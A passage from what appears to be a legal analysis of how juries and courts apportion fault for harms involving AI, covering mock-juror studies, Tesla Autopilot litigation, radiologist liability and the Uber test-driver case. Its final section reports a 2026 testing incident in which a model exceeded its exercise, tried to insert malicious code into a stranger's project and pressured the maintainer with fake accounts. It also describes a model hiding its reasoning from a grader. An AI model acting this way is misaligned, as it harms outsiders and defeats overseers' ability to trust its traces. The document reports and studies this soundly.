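Proportional leakage allows everyone's share to grow at the same rate once the AI has gone. If the AI had a share of *a* per cent, each remaining share should be multiplied by 100/(100 − *a*), and only an increase beyond that counts:

proportional leakage = (V₂ − 100V₁/(100 − *a*)) + (U₂ − 100U₁/(100 − *a*))

In the leaked novel case, one participant assigned 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. Without the AI, the same participant assigned 25 per cent to the victim, 30 to the deployer and 45 to the user. The victim's share rose by 15 points and the user's by 10, so absolute leakage was 25 points. Proportional leakage was about 17. The table shows what this would mean for a $100,000 loss under comparative negligence.

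| What happens to the AI's 15 per cent | Victim | Deployer | User | Victim is entitled to | Victim collects under several liability if the user has no money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer absorbs it | 10 | 55 | 35 | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| All shares grow in proportion | 11.8 | 47.1 | 41.2 | about $88,200 | about $47,100 |
| The participant's answer | 25 | 30 | 45 | $75,000 | $30,000 |

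The victim is entitled to $15,000 less than in the first row, but may collect $25,000 less. The difference would be even greater in a state where a defendant with at least 51 per cent of the fault is liable for everything. With 55 per cent of the fault, the deployer would owe the full $90,000, but with 30 per cent it would owe only $30,000.

Ignoring very small changes, Nguyen and colleagues found absolute leakage in 71 of the 97 answers (73 per cent). Only the victim's share rose in 23 of these, only the user's in 31, and both rose in 17. They found proportional leakage in only 26 of the 95 answers for which they could calculate it (27 per cent).

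The lower figure is better evidence that people turn against the victim or the user. Another participant started with the same four percentages for the leaked novel, then gave the victim 12, the deployer 47 and the user 41, which is almost exactly the proportional answer. This participant explained that the people and the company should share the AI's responsibility. Their answer counts as absolute leakage, although they had not changed their mind about how the three compared.

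"Leakage" is also a slightly misleading word for what the first participant did. The deployer's share fell from 40 to 30 per cent, so the participant must have reconsidered the deployer's conduct as well as reassigning the AI's 15 per cent. People may revise their answers whenever they are asked the same question twice. The participants who had given the AI nothing would be a useful comparison, because any changes they made could not have come from reassigning an AI's share.

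The experiment also differs from a trial because participants could assign blame to the AI before they learned that it could not be held liable. Real jurors never see a form with a line for the AI. Some may still hold it partly responsible, but others may not think of it as a separate party unless someone asks.

### Whether the deployer should absorb everything

The 73 per cent figure assumes that the AI's fault belongs to the deployer. Nguyen and colleagues give several arguments for this view without committing to it. If the AI is like an employee, the deployer is responsible for its whole share of fault, as an employer would be. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania jury found an employee 19 per cent at fault and the employer 45 per cent. The court added the two figures, which took the employer past the state's 60 per cent threshold for joint and several liability. On this argument,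 a company should not reduce its liability by replacing its staff with software.

If the AI is more like a product, the manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost across its customers through the price, which victims and individual users usually cannot do. EU law is about to treat software as a product.

These arguments work well for the leaked novel. The company chose to train its model on users' uploads unless the users opted out, and the model then reproduced the novel's text. Anything the AI did wrong seems to have resulted from how the company built and ran it.

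The case of the deleted records is less clear. The restaurant owner put the AI to work on his own business and gave it access to a server that held someone else's data. If the AI was anyone's employee, it was arguably his. But the company could easily have made the AI ask before deleting files, which is a good reason to hold the company responsible for a defective product. A juror could reasonably divide the AI's share of the fault between the owner and the company.

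Holding the deployer responsible for everything would be wrong in the kidnapping case. The police could not tell which recording the scammer had used, and the AI tool had made only one of them, so there was no proof that the company's product had contributed to the loss. In the diet case, the victim's doctor testified that the chatbot's plan was safe and had not harmed the victim's kidneys, and according to medical tests, the fasting caused the damage. These two cases produced 25 of the 97 answers that blamed the AI. A participant who moved the AI's share to the user in one of them may simply have been correcting a mistake.

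American courts offer some support for the proportional approach, because when one wrongdoer cannot pay, they often divide its share among the others according to their fault. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), a California court increased two solvent defendants' shares from 10 and 40 per cent to 20 and 80. But a bankrupt defendant is an independent wrongdoer whom the others may not have chosen or controlled, while an AI system's behaviour results partly from decisions by its developer, deployer and user.

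An increase in the victim's share is the hardest change to justify. In the case of the novel, participants had already taken into account that the author emailed an ordinary PDF instead of a view-only link. Learning that the AI could not be liable gave them no new information about how careful the author had been.

A juror would do better to ask why the AI seemed to be at fault. The deployer is responsible for the part of the blame that comes from lacking a safeguard it could reasonably have added, and the user is responsible for the part that comes from a careless instruction. If nobody could reasonably have prevented what the AI did, there may be no further legal fault under a negligence rule.

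### Whether jurors change the numbers to change the result

Rules with thresholds give jurors a reason to adjust their percentages. A juror who feels sorry for a victim might set the victim's share of fault at 49 per cent instead of 50 so that the victim gets something. An earlier study by Eli Best and John Donohue found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50 per cent of the fault in states where doing so ended the claim. Because those juries heard different cases in different states, the study could not show that the rule caused the difference.

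Nguyen and colleagues tested this in the third phase by explaining a threshold rule to some participants and only comparative negligence and several liability to the rest. Participants who knew about a threshold crossed it in 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 in the other group. None of the four threshold rules had a statistically significant effect alone. When the researchers combined them, answers that favoured the victim became 3.9 percentage points more common, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 7.6.

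Nine of the ten crossings helped the victim. One participant lowered the victim's share from 50 to 49 per cent while giving the same reasons as before. Another raised the deployer's share from 10 to 51 per cent, exactly the share that made it liable for everything, by assuming that it had led users to believe their data would be safe, although nothing in the story supported this. None of the participants who explained a crossing mentioned the money, so a judge reading their reasons would have struggled to detect what had happened.

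The low numbers are only partly reassuring. Many participants would have had to change their answers a lot to cross a threshold. Among those who learned about contributory negligence, for example, only 14 of 58 answers had put the victim's share between 1 and 20 per cent. The results for the 51 per cent rule were also compatible with an effect of up to 15 points. And participants read about a financial loss in a single paragraph, whereas jurors may spend weeks in a room with someone who has been badly injured.

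Jurors' exact percentages may be less reliable than their sense of who was more at fault. Participants answered questions about each party's obligation and capacity to prevent the harm, two elements of the Path Model of Blame. A party judged worse on these questions received at least as much fault as the other in 84 per cent of comparisons. But when two parties were judged the same, participants gave them shares within ten points of each other only 37 per cent of the time. A rule that denies a victim any compensation at 50 per cent fault depends on a precision that jurors may not have.

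### A proposal to make careless parties pay for each other

Nguyen and colleagues propose an exception for states that otherwise limit each defendant to its own share of the damages. If two or more parties carelessly deployed or used generative AI and unintentionally caused a single harm that cannot be divided between them, they would all be jointly and severally liable. They point out that Nevada and Oregon, which generally use several liability, already make exceptions for some kinds of pollution.

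In the leaked novel case, the exception would let the author collect $75,000 from the deployer, even if the editor had no money. Without it, the author could collect only $30,000. The researchers also argue that the exception would give AI companies a stronger reason to make their systems safer and to insure against harm. Their evidence that jurors seldom move a deployer's share of fault across a threshold suggests that juries would not often invent fault to make a company pay.

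The proposal solves only part of the problem. The author would still lose $15,000 because the victim's share had risen from 10 to 25 per cent. As Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, the exception does not help when blame moves only to the victim, which happened in about a quarter of the answers that blamed the AI. It also does not help if the jury finds that the deployer was not at fault.

The proposed rule would also apply to many cases in which nobody had blamed the AI. Participants gave the AI no fault in three quarters of their answers, so in those answers there was no AI share that could go unpaid. A deployer that was 5 per cent at fault could still have to pay the share of a user who was 95 per cent at fault. The researchers concede that this could burden small AI companies and think the safety benefits would outweigh that burden, but their experiment did not measure either. Careless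 users could also suffer, because a clinic with a small share of fault might have to pay a bankrupt chatbot company's share.

Joint and several liability is well justified in general, because an innocent victim should not bear the risk that one wrongdoer has no money. That reason also applies to car crashes and surgical errors. The experiment gives a reason to worry about percentages in AI cases, but a more direct response would be for the judge to tell jurors at the start that the system's failures matter only as evidence of what the people and companies responsible for it did or failed to do. Researchers could test that instruction with the same four stories.

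### The percentages in *Benavides*

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to the driver, George McGee, and 33 per cent to Tesla. It assigned none to the two people his car hit, so any blame for Autopilot had to be divided between McGee and the company.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, describes three design defects that the plaintiffs alleged in the 2019 Model S: Tesla had not restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, the car did not use a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and the automatic brakes did not respond to hazards outside the car's lane. The Chamber replies that the missing features were not standard in 2019, and that Florida law judges a design by the technology available at the time of manufacture. It adds that a car that braked for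 objects outside its lane might also brake for hazards that did not exist and cause a rear-end collision. This is a fair objection to the braking argument, but it does not apply to the other two.

Tesla's main argument on causation was that McGee admitted he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. That admission shows he was a cause of the crash, but not necessarily the only one. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that Judge Beth Bloom held before trial that it did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. McGee told the jury, "I trusted the technology too much" (Axios, *Tesla Autopilot verdict sends a chill across the industry*, 2025). His evidence suggested that Tesla's design and marketing had contributed to his inattention. In closing, the plaintiffs'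 lawyer argued that even the name "Autopilot" showed that Tesla was willing to mislead people (Michigan Public, 2025).

Exactly what the 33 per cent figure measured is unclear. The Washington Legal Foundation notes that the plaintiffs took only strict liability claims to trial. The jury therefore had to compare a defect in the car with McGee's careless driving, and the two have no common unit.

The percentages determined how much Tesla owed. The jury valued Dillon Angulo's losses at $70 million and those of Naibel Benavides Leon's family at $59 million. The judgment applied several liability, so Tesla owed only its 33 per cent share of the $129 million, or $42.57 million. The other $86.43 million was McGee's share. He had already settled, and the plaintiffs could not collect any shortfall from Tesla. Under joint and several liability, they could have sought the full amount from Tesla, probably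 with a reduction for the settlement.

The split may also affect the $200 million in punitive damages. Florida law generally limits these to three times the compensatory damages "awarded to each claimant". In its post-verdict motion, Tesla argued that the limit was three times its own share of those damages, or $127.71 million. The plaintiffs say the multiple applies to all the compensatory damages, which would allow up to $387 million. On Tesla's reading, moving 10 percentage points of responsibility from McGee to Tesla would have cost the company another $12.9 million in compensatory damages and $38.7 million in punitive damages.

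Tesla supports its reading with the example of a defendant who is 1 per cent responsible for a $300,000 loss. That defendant would owe $3,000 in compensation but could face $900,000 in punitive damages if the cap depended on the whole loss. The example is strong, and the word "awarded" also fits Tesla's reading better, since the court ordered Tesla to pay only the reduced amount. However, punitive damages are meant to punish a defendant's own conduct. If a company knowingly sells a dangerous design to thousands of people, an unusually careless driver in one crash does not make the company's attitude any better.

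For the same reason, the Washington Legal Foundation goes too far in arguing that punitive damages should be unavailable in a strict liability case whenever someone else was mainly responsible. Its arguments that Tesla followed industry standards and tried to reduce misuse are more relevant, because they concern Tesla's own state of mind. A Florida appeal court accepted similar arguments in 2025 in *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, and rejected punitive damages.

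The jury may also have punished Tesla for an alleged cover-up after the crash. Judge Bloom told jurors to consider how much Tesla knew about the danger, how badly it had behaved and how much it could afford to pay, according to Hanson Bridgett (2025). They had also heard allegations that Tesla hid data from the car, but Bloom ruled those allegations irrelevant to punitive damages. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, later said on a Bloomberg podcast that she thought the jury understood the punitive damages to be for a cover-up. She was guessing, and Tesla denies there was one. But Bloom sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, after a researcher recovered data that Tesla had said did not exist, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

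Bloom upheld the full judgment in February 2026. In July, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, who had opened the criminal investigation into OpenAI three months earlier, joined Alabama and Georgia in asking the Eleventh Circuit to overturn the judgment. The states argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. If the court upheld liability, they asked it to remove the punitive damages or limit them to three times Tesla's share. The limit would reduce the total from about $243 million to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

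### The Autopilot trials Tesla won

Tesla won its two earlier jury trials over Autopilot in 2023, according to The Verge Today's *Tesla to pay more than $200 million in damages*. In the first trial over a fatal crash, the driver had been drinking, and the jury readily concluded that Tesla was not to blame, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. *Benavides* was the first such case in which the victim was a bystander.

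Whether the injured person was the driver affects the legal result and may affect how jurors feel about it. If McGee had been injured and sued Tesla, the finding that he was 67 per cent at fault would have left him with nothing in a state with a 50 per cent bar, and with about a third of his losses under ordinary comparative negligence. His fault did not count against Benavides Leon or Angulo in this way. A jury that blamed only McGee would have denied two innocent people any compensation from Tesla, whereas the driver in the earlier fatal case had contributed to the danger himself.

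Three trials are too few to show that this explains the different verdicts. The drivers behaved differently, and the *Benavides* jury heard evidence about Tesla's records that earlier juries may not have heard. A trial over a February 2023 crash could have made the comparison more informative. A Model S using Autopilot hit a fire engine on a California motorway, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother in the passenger seat. A jury might have had to decide what each brother could recover, given that only the driver had been responsible for watching the road. But Tesla settled the case on confidential terms in September 2026, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), which reports that the company has been settling such cases faster since the *Benavides* verdict.

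## Judging the person who relied on or overruled the AI

George McGee was an ordinary driver in his own car. Courts will also have to judge professionals who received advice from an AI system, such as a radiologist who dismissed its warning about a brain scan or a doctor who gave the dose it recommended. These professionals are usually sued for negligence, so the court has to decide whether they took enough care.

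### The standard of care

Professionals are negligent if their work falls below the standard of care for their profession. In American malpractice law, that standard traditionally depends on custom, or what other doctors normally do, which expert witnesses explain to the jury. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports that some states now ask what a "reasonable physician" would have done. *The future of artificial intelligence in medicine* explains that Canadian courts use a similar test and take account of the doctor's specialty, training, setting and resources.

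*Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology*, a review of European law, notes that doctors have not yet developed a professional standard for using AI, so their conduct has to meet a general test of due diligence. Most legal experts regard the AI as a tool and the doctor as responsible for the final decision, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. But the same review also describes an emerging argument that doctors could be negligent for not using AI once it is accurate or common enough. Doctors could then be sued for ignoring an AI's good advice as well as for following its bad advice.

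Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible when an AI system contributes to a bad outcome. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41 per cent expected the radiologist to be legally responsible, and another 41 per cent wanted the manufacturer to share the responsibility.

Negligence law judges people by what they knew or should have known at the time. The adjudicator, however, knows how the case ended, and people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. When a professional had AI advice, the adjudicator usually also knows whether the advice was right, which the professional had to guess. Lawsuits are also an unrepresentative sample of these decisions. A radiologist who correctly dismisses an AI's false alarm harms nobody and does not get sued, so jurors see only the dismissals that went wrong.

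### When the AI found what the radiologist missed

In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested how mock jurors judge such a dismissal. One group read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and another about a radiologist who missed lung cancer. There were 652 people in one group and 682 in the other. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the story, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the percentage who sided with the patient or the patient's family, as reported by the radiology news site AuntMinnie in *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

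| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3 | 65.2 |
| The AI missed the abnormality too | 50.0 | 63.5 |
| The AI missed it too, and 1 per cent of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0 | 56.4 |
| The AI found the abnormality | 72.9 | 78.7 |
| The AI found it, but half of its warnings are false alarms | 48.8 | 73.1 |

Participants were much more likely to side against the radiologist when the AI had found the bleed than when there was no AI. When the AI had missed it too, they were slightly less likely to do so than with no AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

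Some of the extra blame is reasonable. A warning gives a radiologist a reason to look harder, and jurors can expect more care from someone who was warned. Participants may also have thought that if the AI could detect the bleed, any competent radiologist could. That is a weaker argument, because software may detect patterns that people cannot see, and the legal standard is the skill of an ordinary radiologist. The researchers could separate these two explanations by adding a version in which the hospital ran the AI only after the patient had been harmed, so that the radiologist had no warning to ignore.

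Patients' lawyers may often be able to prove that the AI gave a warning. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently with the images.

### Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong

In the brain bleed case, participants were much more lenient when they knew that half of the AI's warnings were false alarms. Bernstein said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people often "fall into a trap of thinking that AI is magic". The researchers think that reminding jurors that the AI is imperfect makes them more tolerant of human error.

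The figure also helps correct for hindsight. If half of the warnings are false, about 50 of every 100 flagged scans show no bleed, and the radiologist did not know whether this scan was one of them. But a flagged scan also has an even chance of showing a bleed, which is a good reason to examine it very carefully, even if it is not a reason to accept the AI's answer. The patient's lawyer could point this out at a trial, whereas participants saw only the number.

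The 1 per cent figure, known as the false omission rate, is harder to interpret because it depends heavily on how common bleeds are. If only one scan in 100 showed a bleed, a program that cleared every scan would have a false omission rate of 1 per cent without finding any bleeds. Participants may have reasoned that a bleed missed by such a reliable system must have been difficult to see. But jurors would also need to know what proportion of bleeds the system detects.

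Stating the error rates made less difference in the cancer case, where it lowered support for the patient by about 7 percentage points when the AI had missed the cancer and 6 when it had found it. Fewer than 140 people read each version on average, so differences of that size could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that participants may have reacted to how serious the two conditions seemed. The cancer case is only weak evidence that stating error rates helps radiologists, though the evidence from the other case is good.

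### Reading the scan twice

The same research group used a brain bleed case again in a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old patient with signs of a stroke. The treating doctor wanted to give t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can make a bleed worse, so a radiologist first had to check a brain scan for bleeding. The AI flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleed, and the drug left the patient with irreversible brain damage.

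In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, knowing that the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), 106 of 142 participants (about 75 per cent) sided with the patient after the single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (53 per cent) after the double reading. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes participants as "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after a single reading, but AJMC's figures give an increase of about 41 per cent.

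The radiologist who read the scan twice missed the bleed both times. Participants were still right to be more lenient, because negligence depends on how much care someone took, not whether they succeeded. They may have been giving the radiologist credit for the extra effort, or for forming an opinion before the AI could influence it. The study did not look into their reasons.

Hospitals would benefit from knowing, since a second reading takes time. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein describes a trade-off between reading time and legal risk. He also gives a medical reason to be careful about when radiologists see the AI's result: a mistaken result can lead them into errors they did not make without AI.

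Baird is concerned that the legal risk discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI. They can protect themselves by ordering more tests, but this causes patients anxiety and discomfort and raises healthcare costs. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, doctors also feared legal trouble if their own assessment of a patient differed from the AI's.

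The AI's result might affect jurors less in a real trial. Participants in the 2026 study were told that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge "ordinarily used by radiologists", but no expert told them what an ordinary radiologist would have seen on this scan, so the AI's finding was one of the few clues they had. Jurors who heard experts from both sides would have much more evidence to consider.

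### Following advice that turned out to be wrong

Legal scholars had warned that doctors who accept unusual advice from an AI system risk liability, because malpractice law favours standard care. Tobia and colleagues tested this with a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, and the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

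| AI's recommendation | Doctor's response | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.77 |
| Unusual dose | Accepted | 5.09 |
| Unusual dose | Rejected | 4.55 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | 3.87 |

Participants cared about both standard care and the AI's advice. Giving the standard dose did not protect a doctor when the AI had recommended five times as much. Participants rated that doctor slightly less reasonable than one who followed the same recommendation.

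In these stories, the doctor either accepted advice that turned out to be wrong or rejected advice that turned out to be right. As in the radiology study, then, people were harsher towards professionals who overruled a machine that proved to be right.

The studies seem to conflict on whether agreeing with an AI protects a professional. Tobia and colleagues conclude that accepting its advice reduces liability, but radiologists who missed the same abnormality as the AI did not clearly benefit. One reason may be that Tobia and colleagues had no version without AI, so their results could mean that accepting the advice helped the doctor, that rejecting it hurt the doctor, or both. The radiology study included such a version and found mainly a penalty for disagreeing. The decisions also differed. A doctor choosing a dose can point to the AI's recommendation as a reason, whereas a radiologist who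 overlooks a bleed has misread the image.

Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of the 2,060 people who finished the survey, mostly for failing questions that checked whether they had understood the story. This left 401 people in one group and 284 in another. Such uneven losses can make groups less comparable, but the researchers found the same pattern when they included everyone, so the exclusions probably do not explain it.

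None of these experiments measured hindsight bias, because every story ended badly. Researchers would have to give some participants the same decision with a good outcome, or with no outcome stated, to measure it. The experiments also didn't measure how likely harm is. In Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, Stremitzer argues that a doctor who is confident that the AI is wrong should still overrule it, because doing so could prevent the harm. His team also hoped to test judges.

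### Taking over from a machine

A radiologist can usually look at a scan again, but a driver may have only seconds to respond when a car hands back control. Joseph Avery's *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* reviews research on these handovers. Some studies found that distracted drivers needed more than five seconds to regain proper control, and others found that it could take up to 40 seconds. People who mostly watch a machine also come to trust it too much and lose practice at the task. Training and explicit instructions do not prevent complacency, even among experts.

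Avery tested whether people allow for this when they assign fault. Thirty Americans eligible for jury service read sixteen reports of crashes in which a partly automated car had told the driver to take over. They rated who was at fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the driver) through 50 (both equally) to 100 (definitely the AI). The average rating was 12.5 overall and below 28 for every report. Of two more groups of 30, one compared the driver with the AI's developers (average 12.5) and the other compared the driver with the company that created the AI (average 15.4).

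These samples are small, but the effect is so large that chance is an unlikely explanation. The crash stories are a bigger problem. In some, the driver had been in control for half an hour or more before the crash, so it was reasonable to hold the driver responsible. The stories also never had a person hand over the wheel, so the experiment could not show that people judge handovers from machines differently from handovers from people.

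A second experiment, with 130 people, made that comparison in a different setting. In the scenario, a judge followed a recommendation from either an AI or a human expert to set bail at $40,000 for a Black man charged with assault, although about $5,000 would have been more usual. The man could not pay and spent a long time in jail before the charges were dropped, and researchers later suspected racial bias. Participants blamed the judge more when the recommendation came from the AI. The average rating was 37.6 with the AI and 46.8 with the human expert, on the same kind of scale, where a lower number means more fault for the judge.

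Avery's explanation is that people look to blame someone who can act morally, and a machine can't. Participants rated the AI's moral capacity at about 18 out of 100, compared with 50 for the human expert and 63 for the judge. Those with higher ratings also tended to get more of the blame, but the relationship was weak.

Avery then tested whether information could reduce the bias. Eighty new participants read the version with the AI, and some of them also read that handovers put the person taking over at a serious disadvantage. The average was 38.3 for those who did not read this and 49.4, or almost equal fault, for those who did.

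That is a promising result, but it does not show that the information made people more accurate. Equal fault is not obviously the right answer, because the judge in the story had a legal duty to review each case and was not reacting to an emergency. The text also stated that handovers set people up for failure, which is closer to what one side's expert might say than to a neutral jury instruction. Answers varied more among people who had read the text, and Avery suggests that some of them may have blamed the judge more after learning that people usually perform badly in that position.

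Avery also proposes that jurors decide what caused the harm before they consider liability, as Judge Carl Rubin had them do in lawsuits over the drug Bendectin. The article's results give little reason to expect this to help. When 35 people were asked separately who had caused a crash and who should be legally liable, they blamed the driver about as much in both answers.

### The moral crumple zone

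Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) is the source of the best-known term for blaming the nearest human operator when an automated system fails. The ethnography organisation EPIC explains that the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. The idea is both a prediction that people will blame the operator and a judgement that they are wrong to, because the operator had only limited control.

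One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. A faulty device, which the airline was already replacing on other planes, caused the autopilot to disconnect. The pilots then made a series of fatal errors. According to Avery, both the public and the official report focused on the pilots and treated the faulty device as an afterthought.

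In a passage quoted in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on lessons from past disasters for AI, Elish argues that the certification rules contributed to this because no certification covers how pilots and automation work together. If the autopilot has not malfunctioned in a way its certification recognises, the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame. American aviation rules also make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, however much of the flying the autopilot does.

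Avery objects that Elish's evidence is anecdotal and that ordinary jurors have no reason to protect a technology. Experiments offer some support for the prediction, whatever the motive. Beckers and colleagues found that people blamed drivers for crashes that the drivers had little chance of avoiding. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants held a person more responsible for a bad outcome when the person's teammate was an AI than when it was another human.

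The medical studies suggest the opposite. In the chemotherapy study, participants rated the doctors who followed the AI's mistaken advice as the most reasonable, even though those doctors were the people closest to the system that had failed. Radiologists who missed the same abnormality as the AI were judged no more harshly than radiologists who had not used AI. The penalty for overruling a correct AI is not an example of a moral crumple zone, because the system had worked.

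The studies of cars by Awad and Franklin reach different conclusions. Even when people mostly blame the operator, they may still expect a company to pay, as the *Benavides* jury did. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites a study in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more.

A narrower version of Elish's idea fits this evidence better. People seem most ready to blame someone whose job was to catch the machine's mistakes, such as the driver of a partly automated car or the judge who had to review each bail recommendation. They are more forgiving of a professional who follows advice that seems to come from an expert system. This explanation is tentative because no experiment has varied only the person's role.

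### The prosecution of the Uber test driver

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was there to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Video from inside the car shows Vasquez looking down, then looking up in shock just before the collision. A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

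*Unsafe at any AUC* treats Vasquez as a moral crumple zone because she was one part of a larger system that failed, "whether or not the operator's agency contributes to avoiding failure". This stretches the idea too far, because Elish was concerned with people who had limited control, and an operator who could easily have prevented a death is not one of them.

How much control Vasquez had depends on which moment is considered. Avery describes the software as handing control to her at the last second, too late for anyone to react. But she was supposed to be watching the road before then and was looking away, which makes her more responsible than an attentive driver who had no time to respond.

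Uber's part in the crash began earlier. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, cited a "lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency". Avery thinks this finding is somewhat misguided because it assumes that better training could have solved the problem. If Avery is right, the case against Uber is stronger, because the company relied on a safeguard that was likely to fail however well it trained its drivers.

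Prosecuting Vasquez was therefore defensible, but the case still resembles Elish's account because she was the only one charged. Charging her did not reduce Uber's guilt, because criminal law judges each defendant separately and does not divide guilt by percentage. Prosecutors may have charged only her because it is easier to prove that one person looked away than that a company committed a crime. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide how much her inattention should count when Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly.

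## Proving what a system knew or intended

The people in these cases could testify. George McGee told the jury what he had expected his car to do, and Maxime Boonen explained to a court why he had programmed a price of 10 bitcoin. An AI system cannot testify, so an adjudicator has to rely on what it wrote afterwards, what it wrote while working, how it behaves when run again, and its owner's records. People without technical training will probably trust the system's own words most readily, because those words are in ordinary language.

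An incident in July 2026 shows how much each kind of evidence can prove. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

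AISI then had to work out what the agent knew, much as a court would. In August its researchers were still unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

### The system's own account

If a driver says at the roadside, "I'm sorry, I wasn't looking", the words are good evidence, because the driver remembers the crash and has little reason to confess falsely. A chatbot's apology, by contrast, is mainly evidence of how the model responds to an accusation. When a user complains that it deleted a file and asks why, the model produces a likely reply to the conversation, which includes the complaint. It usually has no record of the calculations behind the deletion.

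Research on how well models can report their own workings has had mixed results. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one. In another experiment that year, Anthropic planted a concept in a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. Models may therefore have some access to their own workings, but far too little for a court to rely on what they report.

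The answer can also depend on when someone asks. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's technical report on the incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the episode in a simulation. In one experiment they stopped Mythos 5 after every step and asked it about the maintainer. The further it had got with the task, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this.

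The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. It cited the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although Anthropic had deployed it in June 2026. It also inferred that the maintainer was an AI system from signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools, as many human programmers do. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's reading of the evidence seems to have been influenced by the conclusion it needed in order to continue. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these errors, so lack of ability does not explain them. Because the maintainer was real, the researchers may have been less likely to notice bad arguments for that conclusion, so the one-sidedness is slightly weaker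 evidence of motivated reasoning than it looks.

### Reasoning traces

A reasoning trace, the text a model produces while working, can read like a private diary because it is often in the first person, comes before the act, and does not seem to be written for anyone. In one of AISI's reruns, Mythos 5 wrote that a real user was active in a discussion and that it should be careful, then called the setting "presumably staged", a passage that a juror could easily take as a confession.

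A trace, the text a model generates while working on a task, is better evidence than a later explanation because it becomes part of the model's input and can affect what the model does next. If a trace contains a plan and the system then carries out the same steps, the plan is good evidence of the system's goal.

But a trace can leave out something that influenced the result. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by slipping hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match the hint, its trace mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time on average. For DeepSeek's R1, the figure was 39 per cent. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes how an earlier Mythos model, during training, reasoned internally about how to hide its actions from the grader but wrote none of this in its scratchpad.

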